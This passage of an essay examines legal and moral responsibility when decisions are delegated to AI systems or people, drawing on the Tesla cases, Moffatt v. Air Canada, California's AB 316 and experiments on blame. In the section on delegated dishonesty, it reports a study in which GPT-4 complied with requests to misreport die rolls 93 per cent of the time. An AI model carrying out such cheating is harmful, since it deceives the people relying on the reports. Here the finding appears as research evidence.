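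Legislators could also change who pays in such cases. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in March 2026, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla has settled other claims before trial, including one over a driver who died in 2023 when his car, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine, as IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported in September. The terms are confidential, so the family may have received money without any court deciding how far Tesla or the driver was at fault.

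### An airline and its chatbot

A much smaller case tested whether a company can deny responsibility for what its software tells customers. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Another page of the site said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid the full fare in both directions, applied within the week, and got no refund, although an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

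In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

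Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. An employee is a separate legal entity too, and Air Canada would normally have been vicariously liable if one had given Moffatt the same careless advice. The airline needed the chatbot to be more like an independent contractor, but the chatbot had no business of its own that a customer could sue.

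Rivers, however, held Air Canada liable for its own negligence, not the chatbot's. He found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The evidence for this was thin, because Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. He relied mainly on the contradiction between two parts of the site, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one against the other. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence if the chatbot still gave a wrong answer. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts, because it is a small-claims decision.

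### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has ruled out Air Canada's kind of argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which the governor approved in October 2025, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, effective 1 January 2026. The section bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) says that no defendant was known to have used this defence successfully, and its only example of an attempt is Moffatt's case, from another country. The bill was therefore a precaution. The committee described it as preserving the principle that humans are responsible for the harms they cause, however autonomous their tools. That principle sounds like the retention view.

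The final version of the statute expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault, so a company can still argue that another company was more at fault or that nobody could have foreseen what its system did. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that the bill would bar such evidence. Supporters of the bill acknowledged that it would not make a victim's case any easier to prove.

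AB 316 stops a company from passing responsibility to a machine, but it does not guarantee that anyone is responsible. Suppose the care home robot whose hum causes seizures in people with an undiscovered condition had killed a resident in California. Its maker could not argue that the robot acted by itself, but it could argue that no one could have known about the danger. If the family's claim depended on negligence, they might then get nothing. A legislature that wants victims compensated in such cases has to make someone pay regardless of fault or set up a fund.

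### Can a rule reassign blame?

Legislatures and courts can reassign both payments and duties. It doesn't follow that they can reassign blame, but a defender of the transfer view can argue that they can. Suppose a city has always cleared snow from its pavements, then passes a law that gives the job to homeowners. The next winter, a woman slips on ice outside a house whose owner hasn't cleared the pavement. She would once have blamed the city, but now she rightly blames the owner. The defender can add that blaming is a social practice. People learn whom to hold to account from rules, contracts and verdicts, so if the rules change, the proper targets of blame may change too.

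The opposing answer is that the law changed the owner's duty before he neglected it. Suppose instead that the woman slips in January, and in March the city passes the law and backdates it to cover her fall. A court might then make the owner pay for her broken wrist, if the constitution allowed it. But the blame would not shift to him, because he did nothing wrong in January, when clearing the pavement was still the city's job.

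A guilty verdict doesn't make a person blameworthy. When a court convicts an innocent man, people may treat him as guilty for years, but he can truthfully say that the court made a mistake. He couldn't truthfully say this if the conviction had made him blameworthy.

The second answer is more convincing, and legal practice supports it. Courts will make an employer or a school pay for someone else's carelessness even if it did nothing wrong itself. When the consequence is meant to express blame, they usually require the party held responsible to be at fault. Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for what its supreme court has called "egregious wrongdoing", and Article 28 requires a failure by the commander herself. Exceptions include minor offences that need no proof of fault, but people convicted of those often feel unlucky rather than guilty.

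The law does not consistently support the view that whoever delegates work stays responsible for it. If a painter's ladder hits a visitor's car, the clinic that hired the painter's firm owes the visitor nothing, and the visitor has no reason to blame the clinic if it chose the firm with care.

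## How people assign blame when a decision has been delegated

A defender of the transfer view can argue, as with the icy pavement, that blaming is a social practice. If so, it matters whom people actually blame when someone delegates. Economists and psychologists have studied this in laboratories and online. In the best-known experiments, people treat delegators leniently, but it is less clear whether they think the responsibility has passed to the delegate.

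### Paying to punish

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four. One of them, A, had to decide how to divide 20 points among the group. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair split gave 9 each to A and another player, B, and 1 each to the other two. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, then about $2.40.

In the main version, which had 144 participants, A could also leave the decision to B, who gained just as much from the unfair split and could not refuse to decide. A randomly chosen recipient could then give up one point to take up to seven points from the other players, in any combination. Recipients said in advance what they would do in every situation. The table gives the average number of points they took when the split was unfair. In another version, A could delegate to a computerised die but not to B.

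| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, who could have delegated to B | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A, who could have delegated to the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B spared A most of the punishment and gave A the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Many students seem to have realized this, because 56 per cent of those in A's position delegated when recipients could punish them, but only 17 per cent did when recipients could not.

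Those 17 per cent had no punishment to avoid, and they risked losing 4 points if B turned out to be fair. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that some people want the larger payment without seeing themselves as greedy.

Recipients took about 5.0 points on average from A and B together when A chose the unfair split, and about 5.3 when B did. They may have been dividing a fixed amount of punishment between the two, but the seven-point limit on the total could have produced this pattern by itself. When A chose the unfair split, 29 of 71 recipients took all seven points from A. A recipient who felt as strongly about B when B chose it would have had no points left to take from A, even if she thought A was just as responsible as when A made the choice.

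The limit can't explain everything, though. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which observers could punish only the person who started the chain. That person could either keep $10 instead of sharing it with a recipient, or take $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share. Observers punished people less for going through the intermediary, although the recipient got nothing either way.

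### Delegating to a die

The version with the die is close to the test of replacing Ben with a dispensing machine. The die had a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair split, the same as the proportion of Bs who chose it in the main version, although the students didn't know that the figures matched. If A is punished less after delegating to a die, the punishment A avoids can't have shifted to the die.

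A's punishment fell from 4.64 points to 2.98 when A delegated to a die. One explanation is that A had done something less bad, since the die gave the recipients a 60 per cent chance of a fair split. But A's punishment fell much further, to 1.31, when A delegated to a person. This suggests that recipients went easier on A because somebody else had made the choice, which on Kaiserman's view should make no difference in itself. The seven-point limit again complicates the comparison, however, because recipients could spend their points on B but not on the die.

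Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments with a measure of responsibility. They add up how much the players' choices raised the probability of the unfair split, and each player's responsibility is his share of that total. Based on the choices the students made, the unfair split had a probability of about 39 per cent before anyone chose. A's decision to delegate raised it to 40 per cent, and B's choice of the unfair split raised it to 100. A therefore caused 1 of the 61 percentage points, which makes A about 2 per cent responsible and B about 98 per cent. Averaging over other students' guesses about how people would play gives the same figures.

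This measure predicts punishment fairly well, accounting for 42 per cent of the variation, compared with 21 per cent for a measure based only on the outcome and 29 per cent for one based on intentions. But it assumes that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided, because the shares add up to one whenever anybody is responsible. A's share is tiny only because the measure compares A with the typical student, who was quite likely to bring about an unfair split. Compared with choosing the fair split, which A could have done, delegating raised the probability of an unfair split from 0 to 40 per cent. If Ana hired a careless nurse in a town where every clinic did the same, she would be hardly responsible for his mistakes under this measure. The measure may describe how recipients punish without giving a good reason for them to punish that way.

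### Delegates without a fair option

In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) let the intermediary choose only between two unfair outcomes. People who chose selfishly through an intermediary were still punished less, and earned more, than those who did so directly. The intermediary was punished more than when the other person had chosen directly. The intermediary did not receive this extra punishment when they could only start a random draw.

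The intermediary could choose only among unfair outcomes, because the person who delegated had already ruled out a fair one. It is as if Ana gave Ben two bottles, both containing the wrong dose, and the patient's family blamed Ben for the one he picked. This leniency toward the person who delegated is hard to defend.

Delegators can also choose someone who will do what they would rather not do themselves. In three laboratory experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had people repeatedly either decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less through agents, and in many cases close to nothing. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* notes that the delegators tended to pick the agents who gave away least.

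Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the delegator feels less responsible and the agent feels he is just carrying out orders. These feelings are poor evidence that either is less responsible. A delegator who keeps hiring the meanest agent knows what the recipient will get, and may control the result as reliably as if she had kept the money herself.

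### When nobody wanted the mistake

Ana's case differs from all of these because she and Ben both wanted the patient to get the right dose. An experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) is closer to hers. At a German university, 149 participants each solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards somebody else's payment. The delegate was another participant for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

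The person whose payment was at stake could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's earnings or take up to €4 away. Most people were generous, and on average they gave a small reward even for a wrong answer.

| Average reward after a wrong answer | Decision-maker's own answer | Delegate's answer |
|---|---|---|
| When the delegate was a person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| When the delegate was a machine | €0.85 | €1.30 |

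People who delegated to a machine that made a mistake earned about 44 cents more than people who made the mistake themselves. Delegating to a person made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegators could shift blame to a machine but not to a person.

The evidence for that contrast is weak. The result for machines was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and the researchers did not test whether the effect of delegating differed between machines and people. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another may still be about the same size in both. Participants didn't seem to expect an advantage either. They delegated to the machine 56 per cent of the time and to a person 46 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of mistakes they thought they had made themselves mattered most in their decision to delegate.

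The result for human delegates may matter more here. In Zurich, delegating to a person cut the punishment by more than two thirds, but in this experiment it made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the Zurich students were punishing greed, and B made the final, greedy choice. When a delegate makes a mistake instead, people may see little reason to treat the delegator differently from someone who made the same mistake herself. This half of the experiment had only 76 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

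### Asking a machine to cheat without saying so

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people in the United States to report die rolls, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Nobody checked the reports, so anyone could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people reported ten rolls each, either themselves or through a simple program they instructed in one of three ways.

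| How the participant reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, found nearly the same pattern among those who did.

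The last figure should be read with care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a random setting would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But people were not turning the dial at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated as much as they could. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls directly.

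At most 60 cents was at stake, and people may behave differently when their lies could make somebody lose a job. Still, many people who would not type a false number would turn a dial towards profit. The vagueness let them avoid spelling out the lie, but they still knew roughly what the program would do. A separate check found that people usually predicted correctly how each set of training data would make it behave.

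It is less clear that machines tempt people more than human delegates do. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask for significantly more cheating on die rolls from a machine than from a person. In a tax game, they asked machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and people 85 per cent. The delegates' responses differed more. Asked to cheat fully on the die rolls, 42 per cent of human delegates complied, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4, a now old AI model. Newer models may refuse more often. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better when they delegated to machines in a game where a group has to cooperate to avoid a shared loss.

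These results suggest what people may do if they expect vague instructions to protect them, but none of them measures how much anyone blames the delegator.

### Do the shares add up?

In "Responsibility Is Divisible by Two, But Not by Three or Four" (2011), Teigen and Brun found that when people rated how responsible each of two people was, the ratings tended to add up to about 100 per cent, as they would if responsibility were a fixed amount to be divided. With three or four people, the total was higher. The phrase "fifty-fifty" may come to mind whenever two people do something together. In larger groups, people seem unwilling to reduce each person's share as far as a total of 100 per cent would require.

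Other experiments also fit badly with the idea that blame has a fixed total. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced how much money recipients would get. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both of them more, and more often, if the spokesperson announced an unfair decision. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to a story about an AI system lowered people's ratings of the human user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. If a fixed total were being divided among them, the AI's ratings should have fallen too.

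Some studies require participants to divide a fixed total of responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four such studies, with about 1,800 participants in all. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. The team made a mistake, and nothing indicated which of them had caused it. In one study, participants who imagined being the employee put their own responsibility at 59 out of 100 when they worked with an AI and 48 when they worked with a colleague.

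This seems to contradict the finding that delegating to a machine reduces the blame a person receives. But participants answered on sliders with the employee at one end and the teammate at the other, so any responsibility they didn't want to give the AI automatically went to the employee. They may just have found it odd to hold an AI responsible. Lima and colleagues' experiments on bail decisions asked about humans and AI programs separately, and participants gave them similar amounts of blame. A study with separate scales for the two members of the loan team could show whether people really judge the employee more harshly.

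The same problem is more serious in court, where the shares of fault usually have to add up to 100 per cent. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harms that involved AI. About 36 per cent assigned some to the AI. They then learned that the law does not allow this, and divided the fault again.

Three of these jurors had started with identical figures for a leaked manuscript.

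| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror who answered 12, 47 and 41 had only scaled up the original shares, which is reasonable if the question is how the remaining parties compare. The last row is hard to justify, because the victim's fault more than doubled and the company's fell, although neither had done anything different. Of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI, 71 moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user. In about a quarter of the judgments, the victim or the user ended up with more than scaling up would give them. Shifting fault in this way can leave the victim with less money, which is a practical reason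 to be wary of treating responsibility as a fixed amount.

### A social practice or a mistake?

Lima and colleagues draw on the idea that people constructed morality to serve social goals. A defender of the transfer view can use this idea to take the Zurich punishments at face value and argue that if people punish delegators less, some responsibility has moved to the delegate.

Two features of that experiment support her view. Recipients had to consider both direct and delegated unfair splits, so they could compare the two. And in a version with 96 students who played ten rounds, recipients kept sparing delegators, while the rate of delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five. If the leniency was a mistake, recipients did not correct it with experience. But they had little reason to, because they had to give up a point to punish, and the groups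 changed every round, so they could not expect to benefit if a punished delegator behaved better later.

The punishment of powerless intermediaries is a bigger problem for her. People normally excuse someone who could not have prevented a bad outcome, so punishing an intermediary who had no fair option violates the standards of their own practice. To hold a sensible version of her view, she has to accept that people can apply their practice wrongly. She then has to show that they would still spare delegators after thinking it over, and she cannot show this from the average number of points they took away.

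A defender of the retention view can say instead that people focus too much on whoever acted last, and that delegators exploit this. The jump in delegation from 17 to 56 per cent is good evidence that they do. But some leniency towards delegators may be justified. A delegator who leaves the fair option open may contribute less to the unfair split than someone who chooses it outright. Kaiserman's account allows for this, and the result with the die fits it.

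If people delegate to escape punishment, that is also a strong reason for a rule that makes delegators answer for what happens. But such a rule, like the army's rule about commanders, would not show that people remain just as responsible after they delegate.

A better experiment would let recipients punish each player from a separate budget and tell them the exact odds that a human delegate or a die would choose the unfair split. If recipients were more lenient toward A for delegating to the person than to the die, they would be treating responsibility as something that can move to the delegate. Equal leniency would have to be explained some other way. The researchers could then tell recipients how many people delegate to avoid punishment, remind them that A could have guaranteed a fair split, and ask them to decide again. The social-practice reading would gain support if recipients stayed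 lenient, gave reasons, and stopped punishing delegates who had no fair option. If the leniency mostly disappeared, or if recipients kept blaming powerless delegates, treating responsibility as transferable would look like a mistake.

Even then, the experiment would measure only punishment. A recipient who does not punish A may still think that A owes her an explanation for leaving the decision to B. The experiments on delegated unfairness did not measure this expectation, although the best case for the retention view concerns answerability. Lima and colleagues did ask about explanations, and their participants expected both advisers and decision-makers, human or machine, to justify what they had done.
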